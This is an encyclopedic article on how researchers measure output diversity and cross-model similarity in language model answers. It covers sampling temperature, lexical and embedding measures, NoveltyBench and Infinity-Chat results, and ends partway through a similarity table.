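# Benchmarks for output diversity and cross-model similarity in language model answers

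## What it means for answers to be too alike, and how likeness is measured

Output diversity is the degree to which a language model's answers to one question differ from each other and from other models' answers. It matters for open-ended questions, such as requests for a poem, a business name or a film recommendation, which have many acceptable answers. Language models' answers to such questions tend to concentrate on a few of the many valid possibilities, which researchers call mode collapse. This tendency has been harder to measure than to notice, and some recent papers debate how to measure it.

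In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) sent 105 models from more than twenty labs the request "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each model received it eight times, in a fresh conversation each time, and 95% of the answers were "oak", although hundreds of trees would have met the request. When asked for any word at all, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. Oak is a valid answer, since it meets the request, and it is also the modal answer, the most frequent one in the pool. A test that marked the replies one at a time would pass all of them, so the repetition is visible only when the pool is examined as a whole.

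Whether agreement is a fault depends on what the user wants. Models asked for the capital of France should all give the same answer, and any variation is error. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) sorts tasks on this basis, counting the same spread of answers as hallucination in a factual question and as creativity in brainstorming. A single question can call for both agreement and variety. Someone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain needs every answer to agree on drug interactions, but also needs to hear about more than one kind of treatment.

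### Repetition within a model and similarity between models

The 95% reflects two kinds of likeness. Within-model repetition is when one model gives the same answer again and again, and between-model similarity is when different models give the same answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) call these intra-model repetition and inter-model homogeneity in *Artificial Hivemind*. Four imagined pairs of models, in which each model names a tree four times, show that either can occur without the other.

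| Within-model repetition | Between-model similarity | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | oak, oak, oak, oak | oak, oak, oak, oak |
| yes | no | oak, oak, oak, oak | maple, maple, maple, maple |
| no | yes | oak, maple, birch, pine | pine, oak, birch, maple |
| no | no | oak, maple, birch, pine | elm, ash, willow, cedar |

Real models come close to the mixed rows. When Parikh asked Claude Fable 5 for a cheese, it answered "gouda" eight times out of eight, though that was not the usual answer among the other models. WizardLM-2 is nearer the third row. Its answers vary widely under ordinary sampling, but when Parikh requested the most probable token at each step, they became the most conventional of all 105 models. A user who wants a new cheese gains nothing by asking Claude Fable 5 again, but switching models helps. In the third row, asking the same model again helps and switching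 does not.

Human readers can detect likeness without a formula, both between different models' stories and between stories by the same model. Thennal and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, gave readers a story by a model and asked which of two others was closer to it in narrative. When the choices were a person's story and one by a different model, readers picked the model's story in 91% of judgments. When the choices were a person's story and another by the same model, they picked the model's story every time, though only seven sets of stories tested this.

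"Asking again" has to mean starting a new conversation. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) had 99 people and 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o each propose ten fitness products, one after another, with the earlier ideas in view. Within a single session, GPT-4o introduced new product categories at the same rate as a person, about 1.02 per idea. Across all sessions, its ideas covered 89 combinations of fitness goal, psychological need and product form, while the people's ideas covered 208. A user who asks once for a list of ten would not notice this shortage, because it only appears across users.

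### How a model draws an answer, and what temperature does

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token at random in line with those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure. Temperature, written t, is a setting that divides the scores before the conversion:

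p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / t)

Suppose a model at temperature 1 gives oak a probability of 90%, maple 8% and birch 2%. At temperature 2, the probabilities become 69%, 21% and 10%. At temperature 0.5, oak rises above 99%, and at 0, by convention, the software always picks the most likely token. Temperature changes how often less likely tokens are drawn without changing the order of the candidates.

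Further down the list there are also many poor choices. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) pointed to tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together account for a significant share of the draws. When they sampled from GPT-2's full distribution to continue a news story about unicorns in the Andes, the text drifted off topic to "Bolivian Cavalleros" and a quotation about lunch. Their remedy, top-p sampling, draws only from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Jiang and colleagues used temperature 1 and p = 0.9 for their main measurements.

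Wider sampling does not amount to different ideas, because in any answer longer than a word most of the draws settle phrasing. Some people call temperature the creativity parameter, and Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024), in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, put that to the test with stories from Llama 2-Chat at settings from 0.001 to 2. Temperature had a weak correlation with novelty and a moderate one with incoherence. Later models give much the same picture:

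- Deng and colleagues raised GPT-4o from temperature 1.0 to 1.5 and got 97 combinations of product features where they had 89, still less than half the human total. At 2.0 the output was too garbled to categorise.
- In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), moving GPT-4o from temperature 0 to 1 lowered the average similarity of its product ideas by only 0.061, from 0.382.
- *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports an inverted U within runs of interacting models: middling temperatures generally moved the meaning furthest, and both extremes moved it less.

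Temperature is an unreliable experimental control. Parikh requested temperature 0 from all 105 models and found that 47 of the services returned answers as varied as before. GPT-5.6 Sol, which Deng and colleagues also tested, has no temperature setting.

### The stages of training

The probabilities come from training, which has several stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. Preference optimisation then makes preferred answers more likely. Developers often train a reward model on human preferences to score answers, then adjust the language model towards high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and uses pairs of better and worse answers directly. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) prints answers from successive stages of two open models,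 OLMo 3 7B and 32B, to a request for a metaphor involving time. The six answers from after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and from the finished models all compare time to a river carving something.

### Three older families of measure

The oldest measures count shared words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of answers divided by the total number. If a model answers "It was a fire" twice, the set has eight words, four of them different, and distinct-1 is 0.5. BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts how many of one text's n-grams also occur in another. Self-BLEU averages this score over answers from the same set, so a high value means that the answers are alike.

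Embedding similarity tries to get past wording. A separate neural network turns each answer into a long list of numbers, a vector, and the similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, where 1 means the same direction. For n answers with vectors v₁ to vₙ, the usual summary is the mean over all pairs:

mean pairwise cosine = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ), over all pairs with i < j

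Fifty answers make 1,225 pairs. To measure similarity between two models, researchers pair each answer from one with each answer from the other. A mean similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline, as Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). The baseline is the similarity expected without the effect under study.

Averaging over pairs can also give a low similarity score to two interchangeable models. In the third row of the tree table, both models give exactly the same four trees, but only 4 of the 16 cross-model pairs match. If identical trees score 1 and different trees score 0, the average is 0.25.

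Entropy works on the shares of the different answers instead. If answer i has share pᵢ of the pool, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and its exponential is the effective number, the number of equally common answers that would give the same entropy:

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If two answers each make up half the pool, the entropy is ln 2 and the effective number is 2. If one makes up 90% and the other 10%, the entropy is 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325 and the effective number is about 1.38. The rarer answer therefore adds only about 0.38 to the effective number, compared with 1 when both are equally common.

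Comparing the effective number for each model with the number for the pool distinguishes all four rows of the table. In the first row, both numbers are 1. In the second, the number is 1 for each model and 2 for the pool. In the third, it is 4 for each model and still 4 for the pool, so the second model adds no diversity. In the fourth, it is 4 for each model and 8 for the pool.

The effective number should be reported with the share of the most common answer. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. Among the 617 answers that made a single comparison, 85% used a river and the rest were spread across rare comparisons. The effective number was 1.86, which without the 85% figure could be misread as two competing metaphors.

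The result also depends on what one counts. Another 132 answers offered several metaphors each, and counting all of these raises the effective number to 6.23. One must also decide which answers are the same, which is easy for one-word answers. For longer ones, *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) uses functional equivalence, which treats two answers as the same if a user who has seen one would gain nothing from the other.

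### Form, content and noise

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, asked whether such measures track differences in meaning or only in wording. One of their examples is a list of replies to someone who has missed the first twenty minutes of something. "Not much" and "It was pretty dull" convey the same message, while "Nothing, really" and "Pretty much everything" contradict each other. Neither pair has any words in common, so a count of shared words cannot distinguish the two cases.

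In the main test, crowdworkers wrote five replies to a prompt, making the content as varied as they could, then picked one of those replies and rephrased it five times. A good measure should score the first set as more diverse than the second. When the task was to complete a three-word opening, distinct-n with the best possible cut-off sorted 68% of the sets correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Sentence-BERT embeddings reached 81%, and human raters 89%.

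A second test used only model-written text and varied the model's temperature. Distinct-n correlated more strongly with temperature (0.91) than the raters' scores did (0.79). Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes the form of a text. The generators were GPT-2 and another model of its generation, so the exact figures are out of date, but the conclusion fits the later experiments with GPT-4o.

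Newer work still confuses form with content. Deng and colleagues give two human suggestions that both amount to eating more fruit, with a cosine similarity of 0.37, and two GPT-4o product ideas, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, with a cosine similarity of 0.71. People word the same idea differently, while a model describes different ideas in the same style, so the error consistently makes models look more uniform than they are. In Deng and colleagues' data, the gap between people and GPT-4o appeared under both an embedding measure and categories of content, but the standardised gap was two to three times as large under the embedding measure.

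A more serious problem is that all three families give noise high diversity scores. Ten strings of random words share almost no n-grams, so distinct-n is near 1 and self-BLEU is near 0. No two strings are the same, so the effective number is 10, the maximum for ten answers. Gibberish may lower the mean cosine less reliably, because an embedding network could place it all in one region. Answers that ignore the question will lower it, since Schaeffer and colleagues measured a median cosine of about 0.11 between answers to different questions. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024) note in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* that an untrained model with random weights can produce output with high lexical diversity and no practical value.

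People do not separate diversity from quality by default. In pilot runs, Tevet and Berant found that raters gave varied but poor answers low diversity scores. They therefore had raters grade quality first, then told them to disregard it when judging diversity.

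## NoveltyBench: counting distinct and useful answers

NoveltyBench gives a model one score for how many different answers it produces and another that also accounts for their quality. Zhang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University released it in April 2025, after finding that over 90% of 67 recent benchmark papers scored only one answer per question. Other researchers have since reused its questions, its definition of functional equivalence and its software for sorting answers, so any fault in these also affects their results.

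### The questions

The group wrote 100 of the 1,100 questions themselves, in four categories:

- Randomness, such as "Roll a make-believe 20-sided die."
- Factual knowledge, such as "List a capital city in Africa." A model can be right every time here and still repeat itself.
- Creative writing, such as "Tell me a riddle."
- Subjectivity, such as "What's the best car to get in 2023?"

The other 1,000 come from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. Most WildChat questions do not allow many valid answers, so the group filtered them. They first removed inappropriate requests with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier. They also removed duplicates by IP address, because a few addresses had contributed so many conversations that the topics leaned towards anime. GPT-4o then picked questions that had several valid answers, were in English, called for prose rather than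 code or images, and made one clear request. The group labelled 50 of GPT-4o's acceptances and 50 of its rejections by hand, and agreed with GPT-4o 85% of the time.

Some unsuitable questions remain in the benchmark. Of ten WildChat questions that Zhang and colleagues drew at random and printed, one is a request to introduce "audit" as a research method in social science, for which good answers should largely overlap. Another, "Value yourself as a star, sun, and a tall man", has no clear meaning. Others, such as "How can I learn to code?" and a request for a story about a wizard sent back in time, allow much more variety. WildChat questions outnumber the handwritten ones ten to one, so they dominate any average over the whole benchmark.

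### Sorting ten answers into classes

Each model answers each question ten times, in separate conversations, at temperature 1 and without search or other tools. Many services use a lower default temperature, so this setting favours diversity.

The next step is to decide which of the ten answers are functionally equivalent. Two stories with the same plot but different character names, for example, count as one answer. Zhang and colleagues found that word-overlap scores often didn't match people's judgments of such cases, so they labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand. They used 1,000 of these to train a classifier, a version of the language model DeBERTa-v3-large, to predict whether two answers are equivalent, and kept the other 100 for testing.

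The software goes through the ten answers in order. The first answer starts a class. For each later answer, the software picks a random member of every existing class and runs the classifier on the pair. The answer joins the first class that matches, or starts a new one if none does. If cᵢ is the class of answer i, the first score is the number of different classes among k answers:

distinct_k = |{c₁, c₂, …, c_k}|

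With ten answers, the number of distinct classes ranges from 1 to 10. The paper prints five GPT-4o answers to each of several questions. GPT-4o's answers to a request for a winner of the Fields Medal, a prize in mathematics, were Maryam Mirzakhani four times and Terence Tao once, which makes two classes. It named the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid all five times when asked for the best car of 2023, which makes one class.

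Ten distinct answers is not always the right target. Ten rolls of a fair 20-sided die, for example, show only about eight different numbers on average, because some numbers repeat by chance.

### Adding quality

The second score, utility, borrows its picture of a user from research on search engines. The user reads one answer, then asks for another with probability p, called patience, or stops with probability 1 − p. A repeat is worth nothing to this user, and a new answer is worth its quality u, from 1 to 10:

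utility_k = [(1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ)] × Σᵢ pⁱ⁻¹ × nᵢ × uᵢ

Here nᵢ is 1 if answer i starts a new class and 0 if it belongs to an earlier one. Zhang and colleagues set p to 0.8, so the user has an 80% chance of seeing the second answer, 64% of seeing the third and 13% of seeing the tenth. The fraction at the front scales the total so that ten distinct answers of top quality score 10.

NoveltyBench rates answer quality with a reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2. The model's raw scores have no natural scale, so NoveltyBench converts them to marks using 2,400 answers to MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. The conversion matches the distribution of the reward model's scores for those answers to the distribution of GPT-4's marks.

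GPT-4o's medallists make a convenient example. Suppose that its next five answers only repeat the same two names and that every answer has a quality of 8. Mirzakhani comes first and Tao second, and nothing after that counts:

- the sum is 8 + 0.8 × 8 = 14.4
- the fraction is 0.2 / (1 − 0.8¹⁰) = 0.2 / 0.893 = 0.224
- the utility is 0.224 × 14.4 = 3.23

If Tao had appeared only in the tenth answer, the sum would be 8 + 0.134 × 8 = 9.07 and the utility 2.03, though distinct_10 would still be 2. These chance differences in answer order largely average out over 1,100 questions.

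The first answer always counts and carries 22.4% of the weight, so a model that gives the same perfect answer ten times scores 2.24. That score is a useful baseline for comparing the results.

### Results from 2025

Zhang and colleagues tested twenty models, none of them current any longer. These are eleven of them, from the most distinct answers to the fewest:

| Model | Distinct answers in ten | Utility (out of 10) |
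|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.10 | 3.24 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.25 | 3.93 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Twelve of the twenty models gave fewer than three distinct answers out of ten, and four gave between three and four. The other four, all small open models, gave more than five. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the fewest, and its utility score was barely above that of one perfect answer repeated ten times.

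NoveltyBench concludes that larger models in a family tend to be less diverse. Gemma 2 fits this pattern well, with scores falling from 5.66 at 2 billion parameters to 3.03 at 27 billion. The Llama scores do not fall steadily, as the 8B model scores higher than the 3B and the 405B higher than the 70B. The five Llama models also come from three different releases, so they differ in more than size. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o scores higher (2.88) than the smaller GPT-4o mini (2.65).

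At a patience of 0, utility is the quality of the first answer, and the larger Gemma and Llama models score higher than the smaller ones. As patience rises, the larger models' utility drops faster.

The results for Llama 3.2 1B are the strongest reason to score utility as well as the number of distinct answers. It gave the most distinct answers of any model, yet its utility is below GPT-4o mini's 3.11. Gemma 2 2B gave about one fewer distinct answer and had the highest utility. Dividing each model's utility by its share of distinct answers roughly estimates how good those answers were, about 4 out of 10 for Llama and 8 for Gemma. Both estimates are somewhat too high because new answers tend to come early, and earlier answers are weighted more heavily.

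The gap is even wider for a model without instruction tuning. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the same classifier and reward model to Llama 3 8B before and after instruction tuning. The base model produced 8.13 classes in ten answers with an average quality of 1.28, and the tuned model produced 2.58 classes with an average quality of 7.62. If those averages are on the ten-point scale, the tuned model must have the higher utility. Its first answer alone contributes 0.224 × 7.62 = 1.71, while the base model's expected utility is at most its average quality of 1.28, even if it never repeats itself.

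Other tests predict these scores poorly. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, found a weak negative correlation (−0.32) between NoveltyBench utility and MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. They found a correlation of only 0.06 between utility and a common creativity test that asks for ten nouns as different from each other as possible. A model can do well on that test by making a varied list, even if it makes nearly the same list each time. GPT-5.4 did best, but 39 of its 40 lists included the word "quasar".

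### Two sets of figures, and newer models

NoveltyBench's distinct scores differ between published versions, so it matters which version a quoted score comes from. As of August 2025, the leaderboard's distinct scores for all twenty models were exactly 1.00 higher than those in the current version of the paper (3.88 instead of 2.88 for GPT-4o, for example), while the utility scores were the same. That pattern suggests a simple counting error. The lower figures are supported by a December 2025 rerun using the reimplementation in Inspect Evals, a collection of evaluation code from the UK's AI Security Institute. It gave GPT-4o mini 2.62 distinct answers, close to the paper's 2.65 and far from the leaderboard's 3.65.

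The leaderboard had no models newer than those twenty. Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *UnpredictaBench*, supply scores for four later ones:

| Model | Distinct answers in ten | Utility (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 3.71 | 3.43 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3.23 | 3.31 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 2.93 | 3.19 |
| Mercury 2 | 2.47 | 2.89 |

All four models fall within or slightly above the range of the larger 2025 models, so there is little sign of improvement. However, four models are too few to establish a trend, and none is a flagship model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. *MemBubble* (2026), which studies how an assistant's stored memories affect the variety of its answers, counts distinct answers for a more recent OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Its counts are not directly comparable with these because it uses a model judge instead of the classifier.

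### Human writers and four ways of asking

For a human comparison, eight of the paper's authors each answered the 100 handwritten questions. Zhang and colleagues then collected eight answers per question from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro, and tried four ways of asking for them:

- Resampling repeats the same question in a fresh conversation, as in the main test.
- Paraphrasing words the question differently each time.
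- A system prompt, an instruction placed before the question, tells the model that it is "a producer of unique answers".
- In-context regeneration asks for a different answer within the same conversation, with all the earlier ones in view.

Under resampling, the models scored well below the people. The eight authors recommended eight different cars, and for a dappled-grey filly from the mountains they suggested names such as Oolong, Teazle and Greg. GPT-4o's five names for her were Silver Mist, Silvermist twice, Luna Cascade and Luna Mist. Paraphrasing and the system prompt helped only a little. With in-context regeneration, all three models gave roughly as many distinct answers as the people, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro scored higher than them in utility.

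The models could therefore give many more answers than they did when asked in separate conversations. But this method works within a single conversation, so two users who each ask for eight names may still get mostly the same eight. The fitness products that Deng and colleagues collected from GPT-4o overlapped across sessions in this way.

Zhang and colleagues treat the human baseline as a rough lower bound on human diversity because the eight writers all work or study at one institution. But the study was testing whether models lack variety, and writers who knew this may have given less obvious answers than usual, which would raise the baseline. Finding out which effect is stronger would require a larger group with no stake in the result.

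The utility comparison is less reliable. Zhang and colleagues attribute the models' lead to their added diversity, but the answers also differ in form. The people wrote answers like "Greg" and "17", while the models gave each answer in a friendly sentence or two, which a reward model may well score higher. Not all the human answers are valid, either, since one person named a 2025 Rivian as the best car of 2023.

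### How reliable the scores are

The results depend on the classifier, and the paper gives two figures for its accuracy. The main text reports 79% on 100 test pairs and an appendix reports 71%, both with an F1 score of 0.811. F1 is twice the number of correctly found matches, divided by that doubled number plus the number of false and missed matches. An accuracy of 79% means 21 errors in 100 pairs, and 45 correct matches then give 90 / 111 = 0.811. An accuracy of 71% means 29 errors, and no whole number of correct matches then gives 0.811, so the 71% is probably a mistake.

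*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also reports 79% for the original classifier and 78% for a new one that its authors trained on the same labels. GPT-4o and o1-mini, when prompted to make the same judgment, agreed with people less often than either classifier. All these figures come from 100 pairs, so the margin of error is about eight points each way.

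An error rate near one in five can distort the counts considerably. If the classifier erred at random in 20% of comparisons, ten rewordings of one answer would form about two classes on average instead of one, and ten completely different answers would form about 5.5 instead of ten. Real errors cannot be that random, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.76 and the untrained Llama 3 8B scored 8.13, both outside this range. The errors presumably cluster in close cases. Even so, such errors push low scores up and high scores down, so the true differences between models may be larger than the published ones.

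The order of the answers also matters, because two answers can each be equivalent to a third without being equivalent to each other. Suppose the replies to the car question are "RAV4", "RAV4 or CR-V", and "CR-V". The second might count as equivalent to each of the others, though they are not equivalent to each other. In this order, the second reply joins the first, and the third is compared with one of the two at random, so the result is equally likely to be one class or two. If "CR-V" comes second, there are always two classes.

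The retrained classifier in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* takes the two answers as input but not the question, although whether a difference is useful often depends on what the user asked for. *MemBubble* avoids both problems by giving a judge the whole set of answers at once and instructing it to judge equivalence relative to the question. This design is better in principle if the judge agrees with people, but GPT-4o and o1-mini agreed with people less than the small classifiers did.

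Counting classes is also a poor test of randomness. The five dice rolls that Zhang and colleagues print from GPT-4o are 14, 17, 15, 17 and 13. These form four classes, which is a good score, but a fair die would rarely stay within such a narrow range. Abaskohi and colleagues test randomness directly. They ask a model for 100 random draws on each of 448 problems and run a statistical test of whether the draws could have come from the correct distribution. Nemotron 3 Super passed on 33% of the problems, the best result of any model, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed on 5%. Across seven models, the pass rate had a correlation of −0.21 with distinct answers and 0.65 with utility, but with so few models, neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

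Utility also depends on the reward model, and reward models have biases. The three Gemma 2 models had the three highest utility scores, and the reward model is itself an adapted Gemma 2 27B. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 405B gave almost the same number of distinct answers (3.25 and 3.20), but Gemma 2 9B, a far smaller model, scored half a point higher for utility. These figures don't show whether Gemma's answers were better or the reward model is biased towards its own family's style.

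Utility scores are comparable only when they come from the same reward model. In the Inspect Evals rerun, a smaller reward model raised GPT-4o mini's utility from 3.11 to 3.55, while the original gap between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o was only 0.16. GPT-4o mini's distinct count hardly moved, so distinct counts seem to change little when the benchmark is rerun. Some later work drops the reward model. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the classifier but has GPT-4o mini mark each answer from 0 to 100 for following the instruction and for general quality.

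### Whether one model should vary its answer

Zhang and colleagues leave open how much variety users want. A user who asks for a die roll clearly needs varied answers, but one who asks for the best car of 2023 may be better off getting the same recommendation every time. One person would probably name the same car each time, while a crowd would name many, and it is unclear which a model should resemble.

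Consistency is valuable. Someone who asks twice and hears of two different "best" cars has reason to doubt both recommendations, and people need medical and legal advice they can rely on. But if a model recommends a RAV4 Hybrid to everyone, its users as a group see only one view. Zhang and colleagues point out that current models are neither properly consistent nor properly diverse. GPT-4o named Mirzakhani four times and Tao once, which is inconsistent and also fails to reflect the range of names that people gave. The researchers suggest building models that adjust their variety to the task, and studying when users want variety.

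The scoring favors variety. A model that always recommends the same excellent car gets at most 2.24 for utility, whether it has good reasons for the choice or has collapsed onto that car by accident. Replies that name several cars and explain whom each would suit might serve users best, but ten such replies would probably count as one class, so the same limit would apply.

The formula also doesn't match the way the test collects answers. It describes one person who keeps asking for something new and gets no value from a repeat. That person would usually ask within the same conversation, the condition in which the three models matched the human writers. The test's ten fresh conversations are more like ten different users, or one user who keeps regenerating the reply. A repeated answer can still be useful to each of ten different users, since none of them has seen it before. Repetition reduces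 the variety they get as a group, but the formula doesn't measure that loss because it is based on one reader's patience.

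## Infinity-Chat: how similar 25 models' answers are to real users' questions

NoveltyBench compares each model only with itself, so it can't show whether different models give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues studied this using Infinity-Chat, a collection of 26,070 open-ended questions from real users, and presented their results at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. They asked more than 70 models 100 of the questions, 50 times each, and found the answers so similar that they called the effect an "Artificial Hivemind".

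### From WildChat to 26,070 questions

Infinity-Chat's questions come from WildChat, as do most of NoveltyBench's. Jiang and colleagues kept only questions that were single-turn, addressed to GPT-4 models, in English, 15 to 200 characters long and not flagged as toxic, which left 37,426. GPT-4o then judged whether each question sought meaningful information, whether it was just a greeting or a question about the model itself, and whether it allowed one valid answer or several. It also reworded unclear questions. This gave 26,070 open-ended and 8,817 closed questions.

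The division between the open and closed groups is not always clear. "How many atoms are contained in 6.71 grams of sulfur?" is plainly closed. But the closed group also includes a request for an email thanking Kathy for her reply and confirming that her invoice arrived, although there are many ways to word such an email. The open group includes "Create a short summary about the Nissan R390", a racing car, although good summaries of it should share most of their facts.

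To sort the open-ended questions, the group labelled about 100 by hand and arranged the labels into six categories. GPT-4o then applied them to the whole collection:

| Category | Subcategories and their share of questions |
|---|---|
| Creative content generation | not subdivided, 58.0% |
| Brainstorming and ideation | not subdivided, 15.2% |
| Open-endedness | analytical 22.6%, speculative 22.2%, abstract 10.0%, philosophical 3.5%, ambiguous everyday questions 2.6% |
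| Alternative perspectives | controversial 2.5%, value-laden 2.3% |
| Alternative styles | writing genres 38.5%, communication styles 3.2% |
| Information-seeking | concept explanations 23.6%, skill development 23.5%, problem solving 19.3%, recommendations 11.0%, personal advice 4.1%, decision support 2.2% |

The table has 17 subcategories, counting each of the two undivided categories as one. The shares add up to 264% because a question can have several labels. The shares are approximate, since human annotators agreed with GPT-4o's labels only 74.7% of the time. GPT-4o also proposed 314 more categories for questions that the original scheme did not fully cover.

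Answers may be more similar on these questions than in everyday use, because the collection limits questions to 200 characters. Requests this short leave out the pages of background that users sometimes paste in, so most choices are left to the model's defaults.

### The 100 test questions

The similarity measurements use a subset called Infinity-Chat100, because sampling 50 answers from every model to each of the 26,070 questions would have been very expensive. Jiang and colleagues describe the subset only as carefully selected and representative. To check that its questions were open-ended, they recruited 86 people through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research, and had three of them judge each question. At least two of the three judges called the question open-ended for 89% of the questions, and at least one did for every question.

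The judges also estimated how many reasonable answers each question had. They chose "more than 20" in 35% of judgments and "fewer than 3" in 19%, and they often disagreed. One question received "fewer than 3", "10 to 20" and "more than 20" from its three judges. *Reach Into The CHOIR* (2026) reprints the questions with its own ratings of openness. It rates a joke about electric vehicles as high, a paragraph on how the internet shaped society as medium, and both the Nissan summary and a 30-word essay on global warming as low.

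Jiang and colleagues tested whether 42 models gave more varied answers to more open questions. They compared the questions for which at least one of three judges had chosen "more than 20" with the rest. Mean similarity was 0.800 for the more open questions and 0.837 for the others. They concluded that models do not necessarily give more diverse answers to more open questions. The difference is small but in the expected direction, and grouping questions by a single judge's vote would make a larger difference look smaller.

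### How much each model repeats itself

Every model answered each question 50 times independently, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, giving 5,000 answers per model and 125,000 for the 25 models in the main paper. Those 25 are the largest or strongest of their families and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, all since superseded. The researchers measured embedding similarity with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.

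Some of the pairs that they print give a sense of the scale:

- Two 30-word essays on global warming score 0.996. They are the same text except that one ends with "its devastating effects" and the other with "climate change's devastating effects".
- Two summaries of the Nissan R390 score 0.803. One describes a Le Mans car with a 3.5-litre V8 engine, the other an Australian touring car with a 3.0-litre V6.
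- Two opening verses for a wedding vow score 0.563. One is a formal declaration before family and friends, and the other is in rhyming couplets.

A score of 0.8 can therefore mean near-paraphrase or, as with the Nissan, two texts on the same subject that contradict each other.

To measure how much each model repeated itself, the group averaged the cosine similarity between every pair of the model's 50 answers to each question. Of the 2,500 averages (25 models on 100 questions), 79% exceeded 0.8 and 44% exceeded 0.9. For comparison, random pairs of answers from the whole pool, mostly to different questions, scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

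The 79% figure is for the 25 selected models. Across the full list, which includes many small models, it is 70%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average exceeded 0.9 on 61% of the questions, and Llama 3.2 1B's on only 5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also had the fewest distinct answers on NoveltyBench and Llama 3.2 1B the most, so a classifier of functional equivalence and an embedding measure place the same two models at the extremes.

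The full list also gives a clearer picture of model size than NoveltyBench could, because it covers seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The share of questions with an average above 0.9 rises at every step:

| Qwen 2.5 size (billions of parameters) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 7 | 14 | 32 | 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with mean similarity above 0.9 | 1% | 3% | 14% | 31% | 34% | 36% | 48% |

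Some of this rise may occur because larger models are more competent. A very small model makes more mistakes and goes off topic more often, and both make its answers less similar. Jiang and colleagues did not score quality in this part of the study, so their figures don't show how much of a small model's variety is useful and how much comes from errors.

### Changing the sampling and the wording

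The group also tried min-p sampling, which its developers designed to make output more varied. It keeps only tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. The group set this fraction to 0.1, so the cutoff is 5% when the top token has a probability of 50%, and 1% when the top token has a probability of 10%. This leaves more tokens to choose from when the model is less certain. Min-p also makes high temperatures more usable, and the group raised the temperature to 2.

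| Share of averages | Top-p sampling, temperature 1 | Min-p sampling, temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.7 | 91.6% | 81% |
| above 0.8 | 79% | 61.2% |

Jiang and colleagues emphasise how much similarity remained, but the 18-point fall at the 0.8 level is not trivial. The test doesn't separate the effect of min-p from that of the higher temperature. Jiang and colleagues argue that special sampling burdens users with choosing the right settings, and that developers should therefore preserve diversity in training. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute this conclusion.

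Rewording a question made the answers only slightly less similar. GPT-4.1 wrote four paraphrases of each of 30 questions, and 42 models answered every version 20 times. Mean similarity was 0.821 between answers to the same wording and 0.781 between answers to the original and answers to a paraphrase. When different models were asked in different words how the internet shaped society, many answers opened by calling its effects "profound". In NoveltyBench's test, paraphrasing also produced only a small gain in diversity.

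### How similar different models are

Jiang and colleagues averaged between-model similarity over the 100 questions, and the averages for the main models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. These are the figures for four of them, with each model's similarity to itself on the diagonal:

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.882 | 0.751 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
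| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.751 | 0.887 | 0.760 | 0.750 |
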